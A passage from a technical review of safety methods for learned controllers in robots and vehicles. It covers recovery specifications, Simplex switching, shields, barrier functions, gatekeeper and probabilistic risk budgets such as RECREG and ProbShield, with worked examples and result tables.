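The position of "always" in the formula also matters. Chen and colleagues simulated a parcel flight in which a drone kept coming within 1.5 metres of a building as it spiralled upwards, and they set both α and β to 4 seconds. When the formula required the drone never to come too close again, recovery came 73.3 seconds past the deadline. When they applied the formula to each violation separately, the latest recovery was only a quarter of a second late. Scoring each violation separately therefore suits a designer who wants quick repairs.

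β decides how far inside the rule the system has to get. If β is a single step, any state in the safe set will do as a target. If β is unlimited, the target is the specification-compliant region.

### A fast recovery or a lasting one

Some pairs of scores have no natural order. A recovery that scores (2, 5) lasts longer than one that scores (3, 3), but is slower. In *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022) built a controller that finds every recovery that no other beats. They tested it on a simulated car that started outside its lane, with a deadline of 1.8 seconds and a required durability of 2.5.

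| Recovery | Back in the lane after | Stays there for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |
| Intermediate | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
| Cautious | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | (−0.2, 1.5) |

The aggressive recovery steers so hard that the car overshoots and leaves the lane again. The ordering ranks all three recoveries equally because each meets one limit and misses the other. In practice, the cautious one looks far better. It returns to the lane only 0.2 seconds after the deadline and stays there until the 6-second plan ends, 4 seconds later. With a deadline of 2 seconds, it would meet both limits. A rule meant to balance returning quickly with staying in the lane did little better than the aggressive recovery over the full simulation, returning after 1.8 seconds and staying for 0.6 seconds.

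Each decision took 78 milliseconds on average, within the car's 100-millisecond time step. In a second task, with two delivery robots and the same time step, each decision took 11.5 seconds. Chen and colleagues propose, as future work, training a neural network on the controller's decisions to make them faster. The method also needs a linear model of the system.

Sometimes a system cannot reach its original target. If a robot's plan assumes that a door stays open and someone shuts it, changing the robot's path won't make that assumption true again. In such cases, *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) relaxes the broken assumption so the robot can continue from where it is. If the task is then impossible, the method searches for new skills that would make it possible again.

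### Learning to comply as soon as possible

An STL formula can set a deadline, but it can't express "as soon as possible". Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) train policies for that aim in *Fulfilling Formal Specifications ASAP by Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ASAP-Phi, needs no model of the dynamics. At each step the reward is

- the robustness ρ, if the run so far doesn't satisfy φ
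- a large constant r_sat, if it does.

In practice they compute ρ from only the most recent steps, so an old violation doesn't weigh on the score for ever.

The constant r_sat has to be large because a slow route can score better before it complies. Suppose a fast route scores −9 twice and then complies for two steps, while a slow one scores −2 three times and complies for one. Their totals are −18 + 2r_sat and −6 + r_sat. The slow route has the higher total when r_sat = 10 (4 against 2), but the fast route does when r_sat = 20 (22 against 14).

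Liu and colleagues derive a general bound. Let ρ_min and ρ_max be the limits of the robustness score and k_max the longest possible run. Before the fast route complies, the slow one can gain at most ρ_max − ρ_min per step, for at most k_max steps. Once the fast route complies, it gains at least r_sat − ρ_max on every step until the slow one catches up, and there is at least one such step. The fast route therefore wins if

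r_sat > ρ_max + (ρ_max − ρ_min) × k_max.

In the example, scores range from −9 to 0 and runs last four steps, so the bound is 36. This is more than the 12 needed here because the bound covers the worst case.

The proof has three gaps. First, it doesn't discount the bonus. With the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, a bonus after 30 steps is worth about a quarter less, so a designer should set the bonus somewhat above the bound. Second, the proof assumes that a policy can swap the probabilities of a fast run and a slow one. If the same actions finish early only with a tailwind, and there is a tailwind one time in ten, no policy can make the fast run more likely than the slow one. Third, the proof assumes that a system that has reached compliance can stay compliant.

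Liu and colleagues use two properties for recovery. The system must reach a target set as soon as possible and always stay out of an unsafe set. Only the target property earns reward. Entering the unsafe set ends the episode immediately, so the policy loses every bonus it could still have earned.

Nothing else penalises the collision. Scores outside the target are negative, so 30 steps at −5 add up to −150, while a crash after two steps gives a total of only −10. Early in training, before the policy has reached the target and received its bonus, it could therefore learn to favour crashing.

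ASAP-Phi was tested in simulation on a motor, a bicycle, a rotating rigid body and a three-segment swimming robot. Each policy started from 1,000 random states and had to reach the target in time without touching the unsafe set. The limits were 30 and 15 steps, or 50 and 30 for the swimmer. The table compares ASAP-Phi with two other rewards, one using plain robustness and one based on the distances to the target and the unsafe set.

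| Task and time limit | ASAP-Phi | Robustness only | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, long | 97.8% | 82.1% | 95.3% |
| Motor, short | 84.9% | 79.4% | 87.0% |
| Bicycle, long | 91.0% | 86.4% | 27.6% |
| Bicycle, short | 65.1% | 65.5% | 25.3% |
| Rigid body, long | 92.0% | 73.6% | 12.7% |
| Rigid body, short | 52.0% | 51.9% | 10.7% |
| Swimmer, long | 64.1% | 57.2% | 6.5% |
| Swimmer, short | 53.0% | 46.0% | 4.8% |

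ASAP-Phi did best with the long time limits. With the short ones, its lead over plain robustness disappeared for the bicycle and the rigid body, which is surprising because the method was designed for speed. Many of the random starts may be too far from the target for any policy to reach it in 15 steps. But the results suggest that the bonus mainly helps the system reach the target at all, and only partly helps it get there faster.

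In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, the method's success depended heavily on the learning algorithm, although they describe it as insensitive to that choice. On the swimmer, the success rate was 64.1% with soft actor-critic, 13.1% with PPO and 0.4% with A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm. These differences are much larger than the difference between ASAP-Phi and plain robustness.

Making the system move closer to the target at every step is simpler but worked badly. On the motor task without an unsafe set, it succeeded 67.6% of the time, and 55.3% when written as an STL formula, compared with 97.4% for ASAP-Phi. The target in that task is a particular angle with no current and no rotation. The motor needs current and rotation to reach that angle, so it first has to move away from the target in two of its three variables.

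## How does a shield decide when recovery must begin?

Recovery RL starts recovery when a learned risk estimate crosses a threshold. On the surgical robot, that estimate was too low before every violation. If a usable model of the system is available, a shield can compute directly, at every step, whether recovery would still work after the next proposed action. Recovery begins at the first step where the proposed action fails this test.

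### An untrusted controller, a trusted one and a switch

The oldest design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes it as a way to upgrade the software of factories and defence systems while they run. In one example, a research department found a way to improve a plant's yield, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change that code had stopped production.

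The standard protection at the time was to run the software on several computers and take a majority vote, which works badly for upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old ones outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority, the vote no longer protects against bugs in the new version.

Simplex replaces the vote with a check of the state a command would lead to. Sha illustrates the idea with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, a simple checker tests whether the result is in order, and a slow, proven program takes over if the result is wrong or late. A steering command is harder to check because often nobody can tell whether it is correct. But it is safe to execute as long as the trusted controller can still recover from the resulting state.

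The switch also has to give control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable again.

A common switching rule needs no simulation while the system runs. Engineers work out in advance the states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe, then shrink this set by the furthest the system could move in one time step. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes, the trusted controller takes over whenever the current state is outside the smaller set.

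Suppose the braking car makes a decision every half second and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, one step of full acceleration covers 10.4 metres and leaves the car needing 46.2 metres to stop. The rule therefore starts braking at any distance below 56.6 metres. If the untrusted controller would only hold its speed, the rule brakes earlier than necessary, because holding speed for one step is safe at 50 metres or more. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the more general point that precomputed checks need little computation to run but become conservative when their certificates are restrictive.

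### Shields computed from a written rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from two automata. One encodes the safety rule, and the other is a coarse model, called an abstraction, of how the environment can respond to each action. Together they define a game in which the environment and the system take turns, and the system loses if it breaks the rule. An algorithm finds the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in this region.

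One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the tank could gain 6 litres before it could close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. If the valve closed at 3 litres, the tank could run dry, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

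Someone or something also has to choose the replacement for a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe several arrangements:

- The shield gives the learner a list of safe actions, and the learner picks one.
- The learner ranks the actions it would like to take, and the shield executes the first safe one.
- If every action in the ranking is unsafe, the shield executes a safe action that the designer fixed in advance, which can be an arbitrary one.

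An arbitrary choice among the allowed actions is safe, because each of them keeps the system in the winning region. But it may leave the system at the edge of that region, where the shield has to intervene again at the next step. A recovery policy could instead choose the safe action that takes the system furthest inside the region.

The choice also affected learning. On a grid where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. In a simulated driving task, a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded car learned faster and never crashed. That shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, so an abstraction can be far simpler than the physics as long as it is conservative.

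### Simulating the fallback before every action

Computing a winning region for every possible state becomes impractical as variables are added, and a new arrangement of obstacles can change the answer. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks only the state that the system is about to enter. At each step, model predictive shielding does the following:

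1. It simulates the task policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. If the backup controller reaches an invariant set without breaking the rule on the way, the system executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup controller's action.

For the braking car, the backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the invariant set contains the states where the car has stopped short of the obstacle. The task policy would keep the car at 20 m/s, moving it 10 metres closer to the obstacle in each half-second step.

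| Distance now | Distance after the proposed action | Full braking from there | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 55 m | stops with 15 m to spare | allow |
| 55 m | 45 m | stops with 5 m to spare | allow |
| 45 m | 35 m | hits the obstacle at 7.1 m/s | refuse and brake |

If the car keeps braking at 45 metres, it will stop 5 metres short of the obstacle, as the test at 55 metres had already confirmed.

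Bastani's safety proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose the backup controller can recover the system from its current state. If the proposed action leads to another recoverable state, the shield allows it. Otherwise, the backup controller takes the first step of a recovery known to work, and it can complete that recovery from the next state. Either way, the next state is recoverable, so a system that starts in the invariant set stays safe forever.

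The simulation has to run long enough for the backup controller to finish, because the shield accepts only plans that end in the invariant set. Braking from 20 m/s takes eight steps. If the simulation ended after six, the car would still be moving at 5 m/s, and the shield would reject holding speed at any distance. Too short a simulation therefore makes this shield too cautious rather than too permissive.

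The shield repeats its test at every step, so control can return to the task policy before the car has stopped. If the task policy keeps proposing to hold its speed, the shield allows it once more when the car has slowed to 10 m/s, because this uses exactly the 5 metres to spare. The car then stops just as it reaches the obstacle. Similar switching caused a crash in the earlier chattering example because that rule used only the current margin. The car can't crash here because the shield checks the margin that will be left after the action. A designer who wants a gap can add one to the rule, for example by requiring at least 2 metres.

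### What a better recovery policy adds

The shield checks whether one particular backup controller can recover after each action, so a better backup controller lets the task policy choose from more actions. The table shows this for the car at 20 m/s.

| Braking by the backup controller | Stopping distance | The task policy may hold its speed from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 50 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 60 m |
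| 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | 90 m |

Bastani builds the backup from two parts. A recovery policy, which can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, brings the system to the invariant set, and a simple feedback controller keeps it there. Training starts from states sampled at random times in the task policy's runs and rewards the recovery policy for entering the invariant set. The network does not require a separate proof, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) applies the same principle to Simplex, using run-time checks instead of a backup controller verified in advance.

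The test system was a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. The cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. Even a small disturbance topples a motionless, balanced pole, so Bastani computed a region around the balance point from which the feedback controller can keep the pole up. The calculation approximated the dynamics, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the exact dynamics.

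Over runs of 200 steps, the task policy was safe even without a shield and travelled further than it did with one. Over runs of 1,000 steps, longer than any in training, the unshielded policy spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded one was always safe. A shield without the recovery policy was equally safe, but the cart barely moved because it could never leave the invariant set. In this experiment, the recovery policy therefore let the shielded cart travel further but did not make it safer.

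### Barrier functions and gatekeeper

A shield of this kind makes an all-or-nothing choice between two actions, which can mean sudden full braking. A backup control barrier function adjusts the proposed action instead. It simulates the backup controller from the current state and takes the smallest margin h along the way. The system then executes the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

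dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

The constant α sets how fast the margin h may shrink, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. For the car, h is the distance that would be left after full braking. At 20 m/s, h shrinks by 20 metres per second if the car holds its speed, and braking at b m/s² reduces that rate by 4b. With α = 1 per second, the car needs no braking at 60 metres, 2.5 m/s² at 50 metres, 3.75 m/s² at 45 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. The complete method applies the condition at many points along the simulated run, so it can require slightly harder braking.

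A third method, gatekeeper, uses the same test as model predictive shielding but tries many switching times. It finds how long the task policy can continue before the backup controller must take over. Trying later times makes no difference with a stationary obstacle, because waiting only makes it harder to stop. It helps when no recovery is available now but one will be later.

Kim and colleagues compared the three methods in two simulations. In the first, a robot had to travel down a hallway while an obstacle faster than the robot repeatedly swept from wall to wall, and the backup controller steered the robot into a side pocket. In the second, a car drove along a clear motorway lane, and the backup controller moved it past a vehicle in the next lane and into the empty lane beyond.

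| Method | Decision at each check | Task policy's action unchanged, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Task policy's action unchanged, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | closest action that meets the condition | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | allow or refuse one step | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | longest time before switching | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

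The first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. On the motorway, they made the car change lanes even though nothing in its own lane required it. Kim and colleagues trace both problems to "safety evaluation on backup". If the backup manoeuvre would not work at a given moment, the filter can block a task policy that would have stayed safe by itself.

They also prove that gatekeeper lets the task policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided both use the same backup controller and gatekeeper's search includes a switch after one step. In the hallway, gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but testing the switching times in parallel removed the difference.

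The percentages come from only five trials per scenario, and Dimitra Panagou co-wrote the review and co-created gatekeeper. The proof doesn't depend on either fact, but gatekeeper's extra freedom has drawbacks. In the hallway, its plans could extend 22 seconds into the future, so they relied on a very long forecast of the obstacle's movement. Before the planned switch, there may also be no safe way to switch early. If another vehicle does something unexpected in that time, the system may have no recovery available.

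### Legged robots that plan around recovery

Recovery is harder for a running robot than for a car, because the robot can fall over if it stops abruptly. In 2019, Bastani proposed training a recovery policy to bring a running robot to a standstill, then resuming the task policy as soon as that was safe. By 2024, researchers were using learned reach-avoid values to switch between policies on fast legged robots. Zheng and colleagues cite *Agile but Safe*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, as an example.

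Their own method does not switch. It is the one described earlier for the four-legged Go2, in which a neural network estimates how much clearance a backup controller would keep if it took over at the end of each candidate plan. The paper calls this controller a recovery policy, although it is a fixed planner that looks one second ahead. It runs only in simulation, to produce the network's training data. The estimated clearance limits which plans the robot may choose, so the robot's own planner must keep recovery possible at all times.

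Zheng and colleagues collected the data by starting the backup controller from states where short plans had ended, with small random changes to the robot's position, speed and joints. They recorded the smallest clearance in each run. The network learned to predict this clearance from 25 features, including the obstacle's position, the robot's speed and the phase of its gait.

The planner uses model-based diffusion, which refines random guesses in stages, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. It adds noise to a sequence of commands to create 2,048 candidates and simulates each for 0.2 seconds. A candidate passes if it keeps at least 2 centimetres from the obstacle, respects the robot's physical limits and ends in a state that the network rates as recoverable. The planner averages the passing candidates, giving more weight to those that do the task well, and repeats the process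 with less noise. It also carries up to 32 of the best candidates into the next stage. If none pass, it favours those closest to passing.

The table gives results from 50 simulated trials per method. "Look-ahead" is the length of the simulated plans.

| Planner | Look-ahead | Trials with a collision | Trials that kept 2 cm clear | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery test | 0.2 s | 98% | 0% | 31 ms |
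| No recovery test | 0.4 s | 68% | 20% | 114 ms |
| No recovery test | 1 s | 58% | 22% | 273 ms |
| One-step barrier filter | 0.2 s | 96% | 0% | 31 ms |
| Recovery as a penalty | 0.2 s | 20% | 80% | 100 ms |
| Recovery as a strict test | 0.2 s | 0% | 98% | 100 ms |

The planner with a one-second look-ahead collided in more than half of its trials. The backup controller also looks one second ahead, so it probably fails from many states too. This does little harm if the network has learned which states those are, because the planner then avoids them. The whole system can therefore be much safer than its backup controller, provided the controller's failures are predictable.

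Replacing the test with a penalty brought collisions back, because a low task cost could outweigh the penalty. Testing more often also led to collisions. In a separate set of 50 runs, Zheng and colleagues limited how fast the estimated recovery value could fall at every step of a plan. The share of candidates that passed dropped from 72% to 31%, and the number of steps on which none passed rose from 4 to 493. Average clearance grew from 2.5 to 21 centimetres, but 6% of runs ended in a collision, compared with none before. When no candidate passes, the planner has to use one that fails, so a stricter test can make the robot less safe.

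The method hasn't been demonstrated on a real robot. Each plan takes 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for the simulation's 20-millisecond control step. Using 512 candidates and a single stage cut the average planning time to 18.75 milliseconds, and the robot still avoided the obstacle. However, Zheng and colleagues tried this on only one manoeuvre, and on five steps no candidate passed.

### When the model is wrong

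All these methods depend on a prediction. Suppose the shield's model is built on a braking rate of 5 m/s², but worn brakes deliver only 4. At 55 metres the shield allows another step at 20 m/s. At 45 metres it starts to brake, 5 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. If the designer had assumed 4 m/s², the car would have stopped in time, but when the brakes were good the shield would have intervened 10 metres earlier than necessary.

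A longer recovery gives errors more time to grow. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a larger invariant set helps because the backup controller reaches it sooner, but large invariant sets are hard to compute for complex systems. A simulation also checks only a finite number of moments. At 20 m/s with half-second steps, the checked positions are 10 metres apart, so the simulated car could pass through a narrow barrier between two of them without failing the test.

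The synthesized shields have a similar gap. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, this counts as a win for the system in the game, and the shield guarantees nothing after that. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, instead learns the model from experience and includes the model's uncertainty in the test.

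Faulty inputs can make a recovery cause an accident. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore required it to stay inactive whenever a subsystem it depends on has failed.

### When the only fallback is to stop

Stopping is the simplest recovery for a car, and a drone can hover, but an aeroplane has to keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that end in a repeating path, such as a circle in clear airspace for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

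A car can't stop safely everywhere. Suppose it must never stop on a 15-metre level crossing, and its only backup is full braking. At 20 m/s, its stopping point moves forward 10 metres with each half-second step, so at some step that point falls on the crossing. Model predictive shielding then blocks the action and stops the car before the crossing. From there the car can never cross, because one step of acceleration followed by full braking would leave it on the rails. With gatekeeper it can cross, because accelerating at 3 m/s² for three seconds and then braking fully would carry it 21.6 metres, past the far side. But for part of those three seconds, braking early would leave it on the rails.

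A second manoeuvre also lets the shield wait longer before it intervenes. At 30 m/s, the car needs 90 metres to stop and travels 15 metres in half a second. If it can only brake, it needs at least 105 metres of clear road to hold its speed for another half second. If it can also move into an empty lane within two seconds, which takes 60 metres, it needs only 75. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has a single manoeuvre, but a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a popular rule for such systems is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, and then carry it out just before it is too late.

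## What can be guaranteed when the system's dynamics are unknown?

A shield that simulates a recovery before every action is only as reliable as its model, and one such shield failed when the brakes were worn. When the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to estimate them from experience, and the estimates are never exact. The best available guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system never breaks its specification. The designer chooses the acceptable risk ε in advance.

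### Spreading a risk budget over a run

A designer who accepts a 1% risk of failure over a run of 1,000 steps can divide it equally, which leaves 0.001% for each step. This relies on the union bound: the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, even if the failures are related.

If the run has no fixed end, equal shares would be zero, so the per-step allowance has to shrink over time. *RECREG* gives the example ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) for step t, counting from 0, which adds up to exactly ε over an unlimited run. With ε = 1%, the first step gets 0.6% and the thousandth gets about six in a billion, so the task policy is allowed almost no risk late in a long run.

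Safety carries over from one step to the next much as in model predictive shielding, but with probabilities instead of certainties. Suppose the system starts in the backup controller's invariant set. At step t, the shield allows the task policy's action only if the backup controller could still recover afterwards with probability at least 1 − ε_t. If a run ends in a violation, the recovery approved at the last step where the task policy acted must have failed. The chance of this is at most ε_t for any one step, and the ε_t sum to at most ε, so the probability of a violation is at most ε.

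The argument requires a risk-free start, which Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli assume in their work on Gaussian-process shielding. *RECREG*, by the same two researchers, allows the backup policy a risk of up to ε at the start. The proof considers two kinds of runs separately, those in which the task policy never acts and all others, but both can follow from the same starting state, so their risks add up. If the backup policy has a 0.9% chance of failing at the first step and later actions use up a 1% budget, the total risk is almost 1.9%. A designer can fix this by subtracting the starting risk from the budget.

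### Learned dynamics with error bars

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value together with a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the recorded data. The model's length scale is roughly the distance over which a recording remains informative. If the standard deviation is 1 before there are any data, then after one noise-free recording it is 0.1 at a tenth of a length scale from that recording, 0.8 at one length scale, and practically 1 at three.

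Goodall and Belardinelli train one such model for each state variable to predict how much that variable changes in one step. The shield then simulates the proposed action and the recovery, as in model predictive shielding, but each prediction starts from the uncertain result of the one before. The exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so at every step the method replaces it with a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

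The result is a series of ellipsoids around the predicted states, each extending 3.82 standard deviations from the mean by default. The action passes if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one also lies inside the invariant set.

The ellipsoid test avoids running many simulations. A sampling method would need about 46,000 simulated recoveries without a failure to confirm a risk of 0.01% per step with 99% confidence. For a pole balanced on a cart, the ellipsoid test took 1.7 seconds with a 20-step recovery, while just 5,000 samples took 36 seconds. Even 1.7 seconds is far too slow for a real cart, which has to react within a fraction of a second.

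The safety theorem has three conditions. The dynamics and the backup controller must be smooth enough that small changes in the state have limited effects. The models' errors must stay within their stated bounds, which they do with probability 1 − δ. The true distributions must be close to normal.

The cart-pole predictions mostly passed tests of the last condition. In a task with a moving point and an obstacle, the tests rejected a normal distribution at every step from 12 to 20, although the measured skew was small.

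The calculation also fails to guarantee the intended limit of 0.01% risk per decision. The cut-off of 3.82 standard deviations limits the risk of crossing one boundary at one moment to about 0.007%. The cart-pole task has four boundaries, so a 20-step recovery has 80 chances to fail, and the union bound is about 0.5% per decision. Over 200 decisions, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee. The real risk is probably far lower, because most ellipsoids lie well inside the boundaries and a cart that crosses a boundary usually stays across it for several steps.

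### What the Gaussian-process shield takes as given

The method learns the dynamics and the task policy, but the designer must supply the backup controller and its invariant set. In the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the cart-pole controller from the true equations of motion and computed its invariant set with separate software. An engineer who did not know the system's dynamics could not do this. The designer must also know the limits of the disturbances and the size of the sensor noise.

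The backup controller is linear, meaning its action is a fixed weighted sum of the deviations from a balanced state. Linearity makes the controller easy to analyse but limits what it can recover from.

The table gives the average return at the end of training, with the share of safe runs in brackets. Dynamic model predictive shielding, a newer version of Bastani's method, used the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances or sensor noise. CPO used no prior knowledge of the system.

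| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Dynamic model predictive shielding | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, reward for moving right | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Point mass, one obstacle on the route | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) |
| Point mass, several obstacles | 15.5 (100%) | 11.3 (100%) | 8.6 (92.4%) |
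| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) |

The Gaussian-process shield was safe at the end of training in all ten tasks. It had the highest return among the perfectly safe methods in seven of them, counting ties. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and several of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

These figures leave out early training, when the models were still inaccurate and the system broke its rules. The data set also starts with random actions, which no shield checked.

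On Hopper, the shield overrode the task policy at every step because the invariant set was so small that almost every state looked unrecoverable. The robot stood still for 1,000 steps and collected the reward for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli checked each candidate set with 256 simulated runs. Even if all 256 succeed, the failure rate could still be about 1%, a hundred times the risk they allowed per step.

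### Learning the safest policy

*RECREG* does not need a ready-made backup controller. It trains a backup policy, which this report calls a recovery policy, to minimise the probability of ever breaking the specification.

An ordinary discounted cost can favor a more dangerous policy because it gives less weight to later violations. Suppose one action leads to a crash in 100 steps with probability 50%, and another leads to a crash on the next step with probability 30%. With a discount of 0.99, their expected costs are 0.18 and 0.30, so the learner would choose the first action, even though it is more likely to cause a crash. *RECREG* starts discounting only after a violation. Every run with a violation then has the same cost, whenever the violation happens, so the policy with the lowest average cost is also the least likely to cause a violation.

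The shield allows an action if the risk is below ε_t when the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. It can calculate this risk in three ways:

- **Exact mode:** The designer supplies the transition probabilities. The algorithm computes the safest policy and all the risks before training, and learns only the task.
- **Model-based mode:** The algorithm counts what happens after each action. If an action led to a slip in 3 of 50 attempts, the estimated probability is 6%. At every step, it uses these estimates to calculate the risk over the next H steps.
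- **Model-free mode:** The algorithm learns the risk directly, with a separate table of values for each number of steps left, up to H.

The two learned modes assess risk only H steps ahead, so they rely on the assumption that any action with a long-run risk of at least ε_t also has a risk of at least ε_t within H steps. This suits a car that has passed its last braking point, which will crash within a known time, but not a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down at every step. The machine's risk is only 0.001% over 10 steps but 1% over 10,000. In the experiments, H was between 2 and 20 steps, while episodes lasted from 40 to 400.

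The main convergence theorem states that, in all three modes, the task policy's values converge to those of the best policy that respects the limit ε_t at every step. In the learned modes, the backup policy also becomes the safest possible, and the shield eventually stops making mistakes. The theorem does not bound how long this takes or how many violations happen first. The proof requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, which conflicts with a shield that is supposed to prevent some of those actions.

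The backup policy keeps changing during learning. The induction holds only if the policy that carries out a recovery is the one the shield tested, so an update partway through a recovery can invalidate even a correct test.

### Is Recovery RL too cautious?

*RECREG* attributes Recovery RL's unnecessary interventions to its critic, which estimates the risk if the task and backup policies continue to share control. *RECREG* instead estimates the risk if the backup policy takes over permanently. Suppose the first risk is 10%, because the task policy will keep returning to the danger, and the second is 1%. With a threshold of 5%, Recovery RL would block the action and *RECREG* would allow it.

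No pair of policies can be safer than the safest policy, so with exact risks and the same threshold, *RECREG* never blocks more actions than Recovery RL. In practice the thresholds differ. *RECREG* has to divide its budget over the whole run, so its limit for one step can be far below the 0.15 or 0.3 that Thananjeyan and colleagues used. Recovery RL doesn't need to divide its budget in the same way because its critic already includes the dangers of later steps.

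The experiments don't settle the question. Recovery RL's thresholds ranged from 0.000025 to 0.005, which would trigger frequent interventions with almost any critic, and the tables of final scores include no figures for it.

### Dividing the budget among possible outcomes

A fixed allowance per step wastes part of the budget whenever a step carries no risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this with ProbShield, which requires known probabilities for every transition that affects safety. ProbShield adds the remaining risk budget to the state. With each action, the task policy also chooses a budget for every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets can't exceed the current budget, and no state's budget can be lower than its unavoidable risk.

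Suppose the budget is 4%, and an action leads with equal probability to a narrow bridge, where even the safest policy fails 8% of the time, or to an open road with no risk. The bridge needs a budget of 8%, and the two budgets can average at most 4%, so the road's budget must be zero.

In practice, *RECREG* recommends a simpler rule that subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation from the budget. Neither outcome is an immediate violation, so the system still has a budget of 4% if it reaches the road. If it uses all of that, the total risk is half of 8% plus half of 4%, or 6%. This rule can therefore exceed the budget, and *RECREG*'s safety theorem doesn't cover it.

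ProbShield's theorem guarantees that the total risk stays within the budget during and after training. If the calculated minimum risks are exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the safety target. But the task policy has to choose many numbers at every step, which makes learning harder.

*RECREG* compares the methods on four small simulated tasks:

- MediaStreaming: keep a data buffer from running empty while using a fast connection as little as possible.
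- BridgeCrossing: cross a slippery grid without touching lava.
- ColourBombV2: collect rewards on a slippery grid. After entering a marked square, the system has to reach a different kind of square and stay there briefly, all within 10 steps.
- MiniPacman: collect food while avoiding a ghost.

The table gives the average return, with the share of safe episodes in brackets.

| Task and safety target | ProbShield | *RECREG*, exact | *RECREG*, model-based | *RECREG*, model-free |
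|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming, 96% | −26.0 (99.0%) | −21.4 (95.1%) | −22.9 (98.5%) | −21.7 (96.1%) |
| BridgeCrossing, 95% | 0.933 (97.8%) | 1.000 (100%) | 0.997 (99.8%) | 0.998 (99.8%) |
| ColourBombV2, 99% | 19.0 (98.5%) | 26.3 (99.7%) | 23.2 (99.6%) | 26.5 (97.9%) |
| MiniPacman, 99% | 0.966 (99.3%) | 0.995 (99.7%) | 0.063 (98.4%) | 0.912 (89.4%) |

*RECREG*'s exact mode got more reward than ProbShield on every task. On MediaStreaming it fell slightly short of the safety target. The shortfall was about one standard error, so it could be chance, but it could also result from the mode's looser budget rule.

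The comparison probably underrates ProbShield. Its listed settings allow a total risk of 1%, although the targets on MediaStreaming and BridgeCrossing allow 4% and 5%. ProbShield also learned with PPO and neural networks, while *RECREG* used tables, which suit such small tasks.

Not knowing the dynamics hurts performance most clearly on MiniPacman, which has 8,124 states. With exact probabilities, *RECREG* collected the food almost every time and was safe in 99.7% of episodes. When the probabilities had to be learned, the model-based version was nearly as safe but rarely got the food, while the model-free version got the food but broke the rule in one episode out of ten. On ColourBombV2, the model-free result misses the 99% target listed in the results table but meets the 97.5% target given in the task's description.

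Simpler methods sometimes did better. On a smaller grid task with a 95% safety target, CPO, a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty all met the target and achieved the full return of 1.0. The two learned versions of *RECREG* also met the target, but their returns were only 0.91 and 0.71.

### What a statistical guarantee costs

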